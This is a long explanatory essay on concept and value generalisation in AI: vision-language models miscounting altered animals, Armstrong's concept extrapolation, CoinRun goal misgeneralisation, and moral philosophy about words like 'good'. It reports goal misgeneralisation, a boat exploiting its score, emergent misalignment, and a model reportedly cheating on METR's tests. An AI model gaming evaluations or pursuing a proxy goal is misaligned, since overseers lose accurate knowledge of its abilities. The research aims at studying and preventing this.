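Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. They have learned from far more varied material than ImageNet, so they might rely less on simple rules. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* by using an image generator to add one leg to pictures of well-known animals. After checking the results by hand, they kept 68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three. They then asked models, "How many legs does this animal have?"

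These pictures test something slightly different from the cat with elephant skin. A dog with five legs is still a dog, so a model that recognises it as one has classified it correctly. The mistake comes afterwards, if the model infers the number of legs from the category. Zack Davis would say that such inferences are much of the reason for having categories, and in most photographs "it's a dog, so it has four legs" gives the same answer as counting. The altered pictures are an environment in which the two methods give different answers.

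Vo and colleagues tested five of the leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The models answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 2.1% on the altered animals, and two of them got none right. The average across the full test, which also covers logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids, was 17%. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later, did similarly badly. Showing models examples of five-legged pumas first did not help, and some models' answers included doubts about whether the examples were valid.

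Several later tests use the same idea. *HoloCount* (2026) includes pictures of animals with the wrong number of parts, such as a lobster with one claw. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) covers counting, missing parts, altered products and brain scans. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the ordinary pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. The prompts deliberately reminded the models of the usual answer, which probably made the test harder than everyday use.

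*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. Most of the numbers are small, so that difficulty with counting would not explain the errors. People found the altered pictures almost as easy as the ordinary ones, but 16 models did much worse on the altered ones. The newest scores on the test by Vo and colleagues are in *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which used 128 of the test's questions in November 2026.

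| Test | Who answered | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg, 2025 | Average of five models | 100% | 2.1% |
| All seven subjects, 2025 | Same five models | 100% | 17.1% |
| 128 questions from the same test, November 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | not tested | 50.8% |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 62.8% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | not tested | 74.7% |
| Paired pictures, 2026 | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
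| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

Models have improved a great deal since early 2025. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are not their makers' strongest models, so the best systems may do better. On Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, which uses ordinary objects, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% in November 2026. But scores on ordinary pictures are poor evidence of how well a model will do on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score of the 16 models on ordinary pairs, yet it was right about fewer than half of the altered ones.

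### Whether the models see the extra leg

Alzahrani and colleagues found that 77% of the errors on altered pictures gave the usual number of parts. If the models had simply counted badly, their errors should have been more scattered. The models were also more likely to give the usual number when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

Recognising the animal seems to trigger the mistake, however the question is worded. Scores hardly changed when the researchers asked about "this animal" instead of "this parrot". When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal harder to recognise, accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic numbers of parts produced the same modest gain, but they still averaged only 53.8%. Most of the tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off, but switching it on for four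 models added only 3.8 points on average.

Vo and colleagues argued that the models detected the extra leg but did not use it in their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers, and it got the number of legs right 95% of the time. So the information was present, at least in the encoders they examined, but did not affect the answer. Alzahrani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adjusting 14 models internally to give more weight to the parts that mattered. This added no information, yet accuracy rose by 3.3 points.

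A few cases from Zhang and colleagues suggest that some models do have trouble seeing the extra leg. Shown a picture of a five-legged wolf, Qwen3.8-27B answered "four" in all ten attempts, once calling the animal "a normal walking dog/canine". The model divides a picture into patches and processes each as one unit, and it had only 36 patches for the legs. When the researchers changed it to use 910, it answered "five" in all five attempts. Four commercial models, at various levels of effort, made 21 attempts at the same picture. Only GPT-6.1 Terra answered correctly, in all three of its attempts. Shown a flightless bird with three legs, the commercial models answered "two" in all 21 attempts.

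These results aren't typical, since the researchers chose pictures on which the original Qwen model usually failed. A sharper view also isn't always enough. Another of their pictures showed an Audi whose badge had five rings instead of four. With four times as many patches for the badge, Qwen still answered "four" every time. In its recorded reasoning, it named the make of car first and then counted up to the number of rings an Audi should have. It began to answer "five" only after the researchers also built in a procedure for counting what is visible.

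## Happy faces with the wrong caption: methods for extending a learned concept

Anyone could answer the question about the five-ringed Audi badge correctly by counting the rings, but sometimes the training examples don't settle which question the program should answer. In 2022 Aligned AI, a company co-founded by Stuart Armstrong, published a set of pictures called HappyFaces to test how programs handle this ambiguity. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has the word "SAD". After training, the program is shown a smiling face with the word "SAD" across it.

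A typical neural network might well classify these pictures by the word, since it is more prominent than the expression. That would be a mistake if the trainers wanted it to recognise emotions, but correct if they wanted it to read text. The labels are consistent with both aims, so more labelled pictures of the same sort wouldn't help. Armstrong thinks the program should identify both possibilities and then find out which one people meant. He calls this concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to cases where its defining features no longer occur together.

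### How a model and its goal splinter

Armstrong's term for the coming apart is model splintering. He describes a model of the world as having three parts:

M = {F, E, Q}

F is the set of features the model uses to describe things. E is the set of environments, or situations, in which the model is roughly valid. Q is a probability distribution that gives the probability of some features when we know others.

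One of his examples is a gas in a container. The features are its pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and Q is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. If we know any three, we can use the law to calculate the fourth. The environments are ordinary temperatures and pressures, where all gases behave much alike. A more detailed model adds the size of the molecules, which differs from gas to gas. It uses the van der Waals equation, which also accounts for the attraction between molecules.

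For one mole of gas at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the old law and the new equation both give a pressure of about 1 bar for any gas. In a one-litre container, the old law gives 24.9 bar for every gas, but the new equation gives about 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide and 25.5 bar for helium. The new equation therefore splits "a mole of gas in a litre at 300 kelvin", which the old law treated as one situation, into many, depending on the gas.

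A goal stated in the old features can splinter too. Let *q* be the map that turns a detailed description into an old one by dropping the new features. A new goal R\* extends the old goal R if R\*(*e*) = R(*q*(*e*)) for every detailed situation *e* that the old model covered. The goal survives the change of model if there is only one natural R\*, and splinters if there are several that disagree about new situations.

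In HappyFaces, the old goal gives one point for a "happy" picture, and the new model treats expression and caption as separate features. At least three new goals agree with the old one:

| Picture | In the labelled set? | Score by expression | Score by caption | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not smiling, "SAD" | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smiling, "SAD" | no | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
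| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | no | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Armstrong recommends comparing each new model with the original training examples rather than with the latest extension of them. This would avoid the order effect he described with wolves and Saint Bernards.

Not every change splinters a concept. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong points out that a car in a new colour is obviously still a car. But the older concept of temperature has split into at least two modern ones, the physicist's quantity and how hot or cold a day feels.

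Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, objected that Armstrong was conflating splintering with going out of distribution. He imagined a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, which learns to tell them apart by colour. A white cat is out of distribution for this classifier, which gets it wrong by applying the same features as before. Its model hasn't changed. For Holtman, going out of distribution is something that happens to a system, whereas a system can also cause splintering itself by revising its model. The ways to prevent them also differ. We could keep the classifier away from unfamiliar animals, or have it watch for them. For a system that revises its own features, we could define the goal using only features that stay the same through every revision.

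Armstrong replied that an insight about one problem might well apply to the other, and Holtman agreed that the options are much the same once a system is already in trouble. But Holtman's distinction shows that a new picture isn't enough to start the process Armstrong wants. A program that reads only captions can sort any number of wrongly captioned faces without detecting a mismatch. It must first start treating the expression as a separate feature.

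### What unlabelled pictures reveal

Concept extrapolation begins when a program detects that features that used to occur together no longer do. The program then has to produce several candidate concepts that all fit the old labels. After that, it can ask a person which one is right, choose one itself, or act in a way that is acceptable under all of them.

Noticing is hard because a picture has far more than two features. Armstrong's example in the AXRP interview uses pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. The label is "zero" if both are zeros and "one" if both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero would separate the labelled pictures just as well, and so would hundreds of other small parts of the digits.

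Unlabelled pictures narrow this down because they show which combinations occur. If many of them have a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the top and bottom digits vary separately, while the curves within each digit go together. If the pictures instead joined the left half of a zero to the right half of a one, the program would need to treat the halves as features.

These methods can't help with a feature that never varies. Armstrong imagines a self-driving taxi that learns from examples of people driving passengers to the airport. In every example the passengers arrived alive and the taxi was yellow, so nothing in the data shows that survival matters more than the color. He suggested that a system could keep all such background features as they were in training, except those that people explicitly allow to change. But the date is also a background feature, and a useful system has to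 work after its training ends. Someone still has to list what may change, and could easily leave something out.

### Two classifiers trained to disagree

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) present an algorithm that produces candidate classifiers and chooses between them. They illustrate it with a network trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand. The network may have learned to recognise either the animals or the backgrounds, and labelling a single cow in the desert would show which classifier to keep.

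Their network has a shared part, which extracts features from a picture, and two or more "heads", each of which uses those features to make its own prediction. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is one of the heads, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights the researchers choose. L_xent is the usual penalty for errors on the labelled pictures, so every head has to fit the labels. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much we learn about one head's answer from the other's. L_reg penalises a head whose overall mix of answers is far from an expected mix, such as half "happy" and half "sad".

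Suppose there are 100 unlabelled faces, 25 for each combination of expression and caption, and one head has learned to classify faces by caption. The table shows the penalty for each of four rules the other head might follow on these faces, assuming it classifies all the labelled faces correctly.

| What the other head does | Mutual information | Penalty for its mix of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by the caption | 1 bit | 0 |
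| Gives the opposite of the caption | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always answers "happy" | 0 | 1 bit |
| Goes by the expression | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why Lee and colleagues did not simply reward disagreement. A head that always contradicts the caption still depends entirely on it. A head that always answers "happy" has no mutual information with the other head, but the third term penalises it. Of these rules, only going by the expression avoids both penalties.

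To choose between the heads, the researchers rank the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree about them, get labels for the top few, and keep the head that classifies the most of these correctly. They normally used 16 labels, but one label was enough in a test where each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck.

They also used pictures of land birds and water birds, and removed every bird on the wrong background from the labelled set. Their method was right 82.4% of the time on whichever combination of bird and background it found hardest, compared with 34.8% for two independently trained networks. With labels for only four of the new pictures, it beat two other methods that had labels for 128. It did less well on a standard test with photographs of celebrities, scoring 55.0% on the hardest group. A rival method scored 81.1%, but its designers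 needed labels for the groups to tune it that well.

The algorithm also has trouble when few unlabelled pictures break the old pattern. If only 10 of the 100 faces have the wrong caption, expression and caption still agree 90% of the time. The correct pair of heads then has about 0.53 bits of mutual information, and a pair that disagreed too often would get a lower penalty.

HappyFaces tests this condition. It scores a program on how well it learns both rules, using unlabelled sets in which 0 to 30% of the pictures have the wrong caption. A program that used the caption for both rules would average 75%, because it would get every caption and half of the expressions right. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% when a tenth of the captions were wrong, and averaged about 90% over the whole range.

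Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, applied the company's method to an old and probably untrue story about a Pentagon tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. They recreated the problem by training a classifier on pictures of tanks in bright light and empty forests in dim light. Their algorithm then used unlabelled pictures to find a second rule that fitted the labels. Displaying the two pictures on which the rules disagreed most was enough to show which rule had to do with tanks.

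This is a good way to put the question to a person, because answering it requires no knowledge of neural networks. But Leask and colleagues gave no accuracy figures and did not explain the algorithm. A reader who asked for technical details was told that a paper would follow. Aligned AI later described the algorithm as proprietary, so outsiders can examine the version by Lee and colleagues much more closely.

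### The coin at the end of the level

Systems that act, rather than sort pictures, can also learn the wrong goal when two goals fit their training. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts on the left and tries to get a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and then moved it. The agents kept their skill at dodging monsters and jumping over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

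In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake if the trainers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training was consistent with both goals.

The problem is easy to fix for anyone who knows what to vary. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents did far better if 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But somebody has to think of moving the coin beforehand, and concept extrapolation is meant for features that nobody thought to vary.

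Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on levels of the video game *CoinRun* where the coin was always on the right. They then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without telling it whether it had succeeded. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two goals. For the other version, a person looked at one picture of success under each goal and picked the coin.

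| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with one human answer | 71.70% |

Even the random agent often ran into the coin by accident, so the gain over its 55.50% is the better measure. The gain was 3.6 percentage points for the ordinary agent, 9.9 for the prudent one and 16.2 for the one with a human answer. In one level, the agent with a human answer turned back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall. This is progress, but "Solving" in the paper's title seems too strong, because the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels and the test covered only one game and one pair of goals.

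### Too many candidates

One human answer was enough in CoinRun because there were only two candidates. HappyFaces also assumes two, and Armstrong acknowledges that this number reflects a human judgment about which features matter. But the labels fit at least two more concepts, "happy if either the face or the caption is" and "happy only if both are".

In general, suppose *k* yes-or-no features always agree in the labelled data. The labels then cover only 2 of the 2^*k* possible combinations, and each of the others could have either label. That leaves 2^(2^*k* − 2) candidates, which is 4 for two features, 64 for three and 16,384 for four. In the worst case, each yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the remaining candidates, so with four features a person might have to answer 14 questions.

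Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, raised a stranger version of this problem. Bitcoin's blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer nearly every day. Past evidence doesn't rule out that someone who has always wanted a high bank balance will want a low one once the blockchain reaches a certain length. If we have to consider candidates like this, every concept splits into different possible versions every day.

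Armstrong accepted that, but he thinks few of the candidates are worth considering. He would penalise complicated ones and use the fact that human preferences rarely reverse for no reason. He would also consider what people want their preferences to be like, since most people would not want theirs to depend on a blockchain. Filan asked how a program could apply this without someone deciding in advance which features matter. Armstrong compared the difficulty to the problem of induction, which scientists face whenever they assume the future will be like the past.

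The comparison is fair, since the possibility that gravity might reverse doesn't stop anyone from using physics. But it means that a program can't use the formal definition of splintering to decide which candidates to take seriously. The definition applies only to "natural" ways of carrying a goal over, and Armstrong acknowledges that such terms are loose. People have to supply some of the judgment, as they did when they chose which traits of a dolphin to count.

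### When to ask and when to be cautious

Armstrong told AXRP that he sees asking humans to choose between candidate concepts as a stopgap for current systems, though many people wrongly think he relies on it. He thinks it is harder to get the right concept among the candidates. He imagines an AI that has learned from videos of happy people and can't tell whether we want more such videos or more happy people. If it has got that far, he thinks, most of the problem is solved.

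A system that can't ask can still try to do reasonably well under every candidate, but the result depends on how it combines the scores. Suppose one plan scores 10 under one candidate and 0.1 under the other, while a second plan scores 4 under both. Averaging favours the first plan, by 5.05 to 4. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the scores instead, which favours the more balanced second plan, by about 2.8 to 0. The prudent CoinRun agent used an average, which caused little trouble because an agent can both get the coin and head for the end of the level. Neither method helps when the candidates are exact opposites, and Armstrong calls this kind of combination a placeholder rather than a full method.

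Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives an example in which asking seems the obvious choice. A robot learns to make coffee on a worktop that never has anything else on it, and then finds a vase in the way. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut thinks the robot should ask, and do nothing risky until help arrives. As with the flea treatment, even a small chance of serious harm is enough reason to ask first.

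That only works if the robot notices that the vase matters. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested an agent that could ask for help in CoinRun when it was unsure what to do. Asking improved its results, but the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already made its mistake.

Plaut reports further tests from 2026, in which a mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Two sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Asking when even the agent's most probable action had a low probability worked better. So did asking with a fixed probability at every step, because an agent that has been in a level for a long time has probably missed the coin. Plaut points out that this second rule works only because running to the wall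 does no harm. It would work poorly for the coffee robot, which could break the vase in its first few seconds.

Holtman told Armstrong that measures of uncertainty suppress many kinds of failure but won't catch every bad situation. Armstrong answered that detection is a matter of degree and only one part of the process. That is reasonable, but the later steps can't begin until the system detects something, and in CoinRun the warning sign was only a small yellow object in an unusual place.

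An agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal also has no reason to ask about it. Plaut agrees. He wants to build asking into training, so that the agent stays uncertain about its goal and benefits from the answers, rather than use it to catch such an agent after its release.

Other researchers have gone back to varying the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that runs past coins has high regret when the coin is in the middle, so it gets more practice on those levels. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would be less useful, since some levels might offer little reward to any player. Nobody has to guess which proxy the agent has learned, but the set of possible levels must still include some where the coin has moved.

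Armstrong now works on value generalisation, which means extending human values to situations nobody has faced before. He divides the problem into noticing that a situation is new in a way that matters, identifying the relevant concepts, and extending the values correctly. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, August 2026) lists solutions to all three among the results he hopes to produce if he gets funding and a small research team.

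## The plucked chicken: extending "human" and other words that carry moral weight

Armstrong now works on the problem of value generalisation, which concerns words such as "human" and "suffering" that people would want to use in an AI system's goals. Philosophers have long found "human" hard to define. In *Vitae philosophorum*, a collection of philosophers' lives (translated by R. D. Hicks, 1925), Diogenes Laertius says Plato won applause for defining man as a featherless animal with two feet. Another philosopher, Diogenes of Sinope, plucked a fowl, carried it into the lecture room and said, "Here is Plato's man." Someone then added "having broad nails" to the definition.

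The story may be only a joke. *A Joke in Diogenes Laertius* (2007) points out that the Greek for "broad-nailed" sounds much like the word for "Platonic", so the improved definition sounds something like "Platonic featherless biped". On this reading, even the applause was included for comic effect. If so, the story is poor evidence about what happened in Plato's school, but it still works as a thought experiment because everyone who hears it knows that the chicken isn't a man.

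The definition comes from Plato's *Statesman*, which Harold North Fowler also translated in 1925. A visitor and a young man try to say what a king does by treating him as a kind of herdsman, so they have to distinguish his herd from other tame animals. One method divides walking animals by whether they have horns, then by whether they breed with other kinds, then by their number of feet, which leaves people paired with pigs. A shorter method separates two-footed animals from four-footed ones, then uses feathers to separate people from birds, the only other two-footed animals. So "featherless biped" began as what Armstrong would call a distinction, and it correctly separated people from birds as long as the birds had feathers.

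The young man had started by dividing living things into humans and beasts. The visitor objected that a crane, if it could give names, might separate cranes from all other living things, people included, and call the others "beasts". Giving everything left over a single name doesn't make it a class. This matters more when protection depends on the word, because the people drawing the line have usually put themselves in the protected group.

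### What the audience already knew

Everyone could see that the chicken wasn't human without the clause about nails, and the new definition isn't much better than the old one. A chimpanzee that learned to walk upright would satisfy it, and a woman who had lost a leg would not, but neither case would change anyone's mind about who is human.

The chicken is an easy case, though, because it fails every test for being human. An uploaded mind, a hypothetical computer copy of someone's brain that thinks and remembers as that person did, would pass some tests and fail others.

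| Case | Descent | Genome | Anatomy | Behaviour | Social role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plucked chicken | chicken | chicken | chicken | chicken | food, or an exhibit |
| HeLa cells | human | human, rearranged | cells in a dish | grow and divide | laboratory material |
| Uploaded mind | copied from a human | none | none | human | whatever people allow it |

The story shows that people can know more about a category than their definition of it includes. But it gives no reason to think they already know whether the uploaded mind is human.

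### Why a goal can't drop "human"

In August 2026 Armstrong contrasted the concepts people use to describe the world with those they use to say what they want. Scientists refined the concept of heat, and they discarded vitalism, the theory that living things run on a special life force, once it stopped explaining anything. An AI system might likewise stop using "human" in its predictions if tracking atoms worked better. But if its goal is to prevent human suffering, it can't drop "human" without losing the goal, unless its new picture of the world includes another way to identify whose suffering to prevent.

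When a system replaces its old features with new ones, empirical generalisation requires only that the new features help it achieve its original goal. Value generalisation also requires the system to restate that goal correctly in terms of the new features. Armstrong gives the example of a video game in which a boat scores the most points by spinning endlessly. A program can discover this by exploring, but it needs more than exploration to work out that the people who set the scoring didn't want a spinning boat.

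He also thinks the two kinds of generalisation differ in how we could check them. With unlimited computing power and observations, a system could eventually learn every empirical fact by testing its theories against the world. But observation could not settle whether it should count an uploaded mind as human when the aim is to prevent suffering, because that is partly a moral choice.

People drop moral concepts too. Few governments now defend the divine right of kings, and many have stopped punishing blasphemy. But people gave up these concepts after arguing about whether the concepts deserved any authority, not because they were useless for prediction. A system that stopped caring about humans because it could forecast better by modeling atoms would have changed its goal for a reason unrelated to that goal.

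### Naive, guided and explicit generalisation

Armstrong distinguishes three ways a system might extend a concept. In naive generalisation, it keeps applying the concept as it learned it in training, like the classifier that called a husky in snow a wolf. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it, so most of the good judgment comes from them. In explicit generalisation, the system can extend concepts reliably by itself, much as people do, and human oversight helps but isn't essential.

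He wants the third kind, built into the system's goals from the start. A system could become clever enough to predict exactly what people would want in a new situation and still pursue something else. He also doubts that a long series of human corrections will add up to an ability to generalise, since people supply the judgments that the system failed to reach.

His programme has three stages, one for each part of the problem. In the first, a system learns to recognise new situations that matter to people's values, and to stop when it meets one. Most new situations don't matter in this way, so a system that stopped for all of them would be useless. In the second, it works out which concepts bear on the case, which would let it ask a person a sensible question. In the third, it reaches a verdict, looks for faults in it and tries again, with less and less help.

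He thinks language models are already good at the discussion this third stage needs, but only if someone has described the situation properly. A description can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or make slavery sound ideal, by leaving out the central facts and dwelling on minor ones. A model that reasons well from such a description will reach a bad verdict.

Armstrong expects this research to make AI systems more capable as well as better behaved, because a system that can work out what "happiness" should mean in an unfamiliar setting can probably apply the same skill to any other goal. He concludes that researchers should do the work early, on weaker systems that people can still control. That follows if value generalisation is as necessary as he thinks. Otherwise, researchers would be developing a dangerous ability for a benefit they could have got another way.

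### A small, pale and rather stupid fellow

Armstrong disguised the chicken to test whether a model would notice a misleading description. He told Claude 5 Fable about a scientist who defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. One listener, A, grabs "one of his fellows", B, by the neck and argues that B is not a real human because B is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener, C, replies that B fits the description and that it would be wrong to exclude him. Armstrong asked the model who was right.

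The model sided with C, answering that the definition doesn't mention size, colour or intelligence, and that any definition excluding small, pale or slow people would be wrong. It also recognised the resemblance to Diogenes and suggested that A should have fetched a plucked bird instead of grabbing his neighbour, but it didn't consider that B might be the bird.

This result is weak evidence of a difference between models and people. Armstrong reports one answer from one model to one prompt. He admits that "fellow" often means a person, and says he meant the wording to mislead. He also writes that *we* would probably have concluded from such a description that the fellow was human, so the model made the mistake he expects people to make. A proper test would give many such stories to both people and models, add clues such as claws a few at a time, and count how many it took to prompt a question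 about what B was.

The model's reasoning was also better than its conclusion. The reasoning was that we are far surer that B is human than we are of any definition, so a definition that excluded him would be wrong. That is the lesson of the original story, but the model applied it to the wrong animal.

One commenter thought the test mostly measured how little information the model had. Diogenes's audience saw the bird, and a single look conveys far more than 17,000 bits. The phrase "a featherless biped" takes perhaps five tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads. If each token is one choice out of about 100,000, the phrase carries 5 × log₂(100,000), or about 83 bits.

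Armstrong agreed that a good enough system for describing scenes would solve this particular problem. But he thinks such systems will fail in other unfamiliar situations. His evidence is that self-driving cars still need human oversight. The tests with five-legged animals partly support him, though less so for newer models.

### Whether models lack strong generalisation

The test was meant to illustrate Armstrong's larger claim that people have an ability he calls strong generalisation and current language models don't. He means the mix of skills that lets someone keep pursuing an aim in an unfamiliar situation without losing track of what is going on. He thinks people do most of this without conscious reasoning, so models wouldn't learn it by reading what people write. In his view, models remix an enormous amount of training data and engineers patch the failures, which is why AI still feels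 on the verge of general intelligence, as it did in 2022.

That is hard to believe of 2026, when AI systems proved conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Those proofs weren't in the training data for the systems to remix. Armstrong could answer that mathematics is a favourable case, because a system can check a proof and try again, whereas nobody can check a verdict about uploaded minds that way. This answer is reasonable, but Armstrong would have to give up part of the claim to make it. It suggests that models can now generalise very well where they can test the results, and leaves open how well they generalise elsewhere.

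Another commenter thought that language models generalise worse than humans but that people exaggerate the gap. This commenter suggested that household robots would be a better test than most benchmarks, because new situations keep arising in homes. The commenter also stressed that a system can extend its skills without extending its values, and Armstrong strongly agreed. A third example from the comments fits this point. GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly cheated so much on its tests that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, could not properly measure what it could do.

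There is also evidence that models generalise values too readily. Qureshi (2026) summarises an interview about emergent misalignment with Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI. When researchers train a well-behaved model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, it starts behaving badly in unrelated ways. A system that only memorised its examples wouldn't do this. The model seems to take something like the wrong character from the examples and extend it to other situations. This counts against the idea that models barely extend values, but it supports Armstrong's worry that nobody has made them do it correctly.

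He concedes that both sides can find support in the record, one in skills that keep improving and the other in the fresh failure that follows every patch. His programme doesn't depend on winning this argument, because he thinks the work on values becomes more urgent if models do turn out to generalise strongly.

### Whether "good" works like "cat"

Even if a system could extend concepts as well as any person, it would still matter what a moral word refers to, if it refers to anything. Putnam thought "cat" covers whatever shares the nature of the examples we learned the word from. If "good" works the same way, good things share a nature that a system could try to discover.

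The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that every definition of "good" faces a problem similar to the one the plucked chicken raised for the definition of "human". *'Good' On Twin Earth* (Sayre-McCord, 1997) illustrates this with the proposal that a thing is good if we desire to desire it. Someone who fully understands the proposal can still ask whether what we desire to desire is good. Moore thought a question like this would stay open for any definition, and concluded that "good" names a simple property that the sciences can't discover.

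Putnam's account of water suggests a solution. For centuries people could sensibly have asked whether water was H2O, even though it was H2O all along. So an open question shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but they might still refer to the same thing.

Boyd developed this idea in 1988. He defended moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and he held that these facts are natural. (The meaning of "natural" here is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* entry considers "known scientifically", but notes that philosophers disagree about which methods are scientific.) Boyd had described species as property clusters, and he proposed that moral goodness is one too.

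This cluster consists of things that satisfy important human needs, such as health, love and friendship, shared work, control over one's own life, art and recreation. They tend to occur together, partly because each, in moderation, helps sustain the others, and partly because mutual respect, democracy and access to education help sustain them all. An action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or the arrangements that sustain them. Boyd compares promoting these goods to designing a car, where economy, comfort and performance can conflict, but a good engineer finds designs that improve them together.

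On this view, we discover what is good partly by trying things. Boyd thinks people could see the full "moral peculiarity of slavery" only after they had learned from the first limited democracies what self-government was like. He also accepts that some cases have no answer. Evolution produces animals in between two species, and a sharper definition would only hide this. "Healthy" is similar, since medicine can settle many doubtful cases but not all of them. An uploaded mind might be a case with no answer for "good" or "human", and if so, more research would not settle it.

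Boyd wanted to show that moral realism was plausible and did not claim to have proved his version of it, which he said rested on optimistic claims about human potential. If the goods he lists often undermine one another, there may be no cluster for "good" to name.

### Moral Twin Earth

The best-known objection to Boyd adapts Putnam's Twin Earth. Horgan and Timmons (1996) tell a version with Martians in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, and Väyrynen clearly explains the original in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*.

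Imagine people on Earth call an act "good" when it produces the most happiness overall. On Moral Twin Earth, people call an act "good" when they could will everyone to act on the same principle. Both groups use the word to decide what to do and to praise and blame one another. Now suppose an Earthling says killing one innocent person to save many would be good, and someone on Moral Twin Earth says it would not.

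If "good" works like "water", each speaker's word refers to whatever has shaped its use in that speaker's community. The two words then refer to different properties, and both speakers could be right. But it seems obvious that they disagree. Horgan and Timmons conclude that Boyd's theory ties the meaning of "good" too closely to one group's habits, and leads to the relativism that moral realists want to avoid.

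They think this could also happen on Earth. Putnam once described a dispute with a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, over whether governments may spend money on welfare at all. Both men had thought hard about it, and neither seemed likely to change his mind. If different principles guided how each man used "wrong", Boyd's theory seems to imply that the two men were talking past each other.

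Väyrynen replies that the objection leaves out a condition in Boyd's theory. For "good" to refer to a property, the property must influence how people use the word, and what they say with it must also tend to become more accurate about that property over time. If people on both planets kept reasoning without bias and their views converged, they were probably talking about the same thing all along, and one or both groups had an inferior theory of it. If their views never converged, then at least one group must have started from worse beliefs, used less reliable methods or given the word a different role. In that case, Väyrynen argues, it is no longer obvious that they mean the same thing by "good".

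This reply works well against a thought experiment that relies on an obvious answer. Its drawback is that whether two groups mean the same thing then depends on where their arguments would eventually lead, which nobody can look up. Väyrynen also leaves open whether Boyd's condition is correct.

Sayre-McCord instead proposes that moral words refer to moral kinds, whose members may have little in common from a scientist's point of view. He agrees that "good" resembles a natural-kind word in having no useful definition and in referring to something people can be wrong about. But we don't let any scientist tell us what is good the way we let chemists tell us what water is. We revise our view of what is good as our moral theory changes. If he is right, people on the two planets could really be disagreeing about one moral kind, even though different natural properties had shaped their habits. It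 would also mean that no one can help with "good" the way a zoologist helps with "cat", because the experts on moral theory are the people who disagree.

Others question how much the thought experiment shows. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, argue that one kind of naturalist has no special trouble explaining moral disagreement between communities. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, asks what sort of evidence should count for or against a theory of what moral words mean. That seems a fair question for everyone here, since our reactions to imaginary planets are weak evidence for a theory of "good", just as Leslie thought they were for a theory of cats.

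### "All men are created equal"

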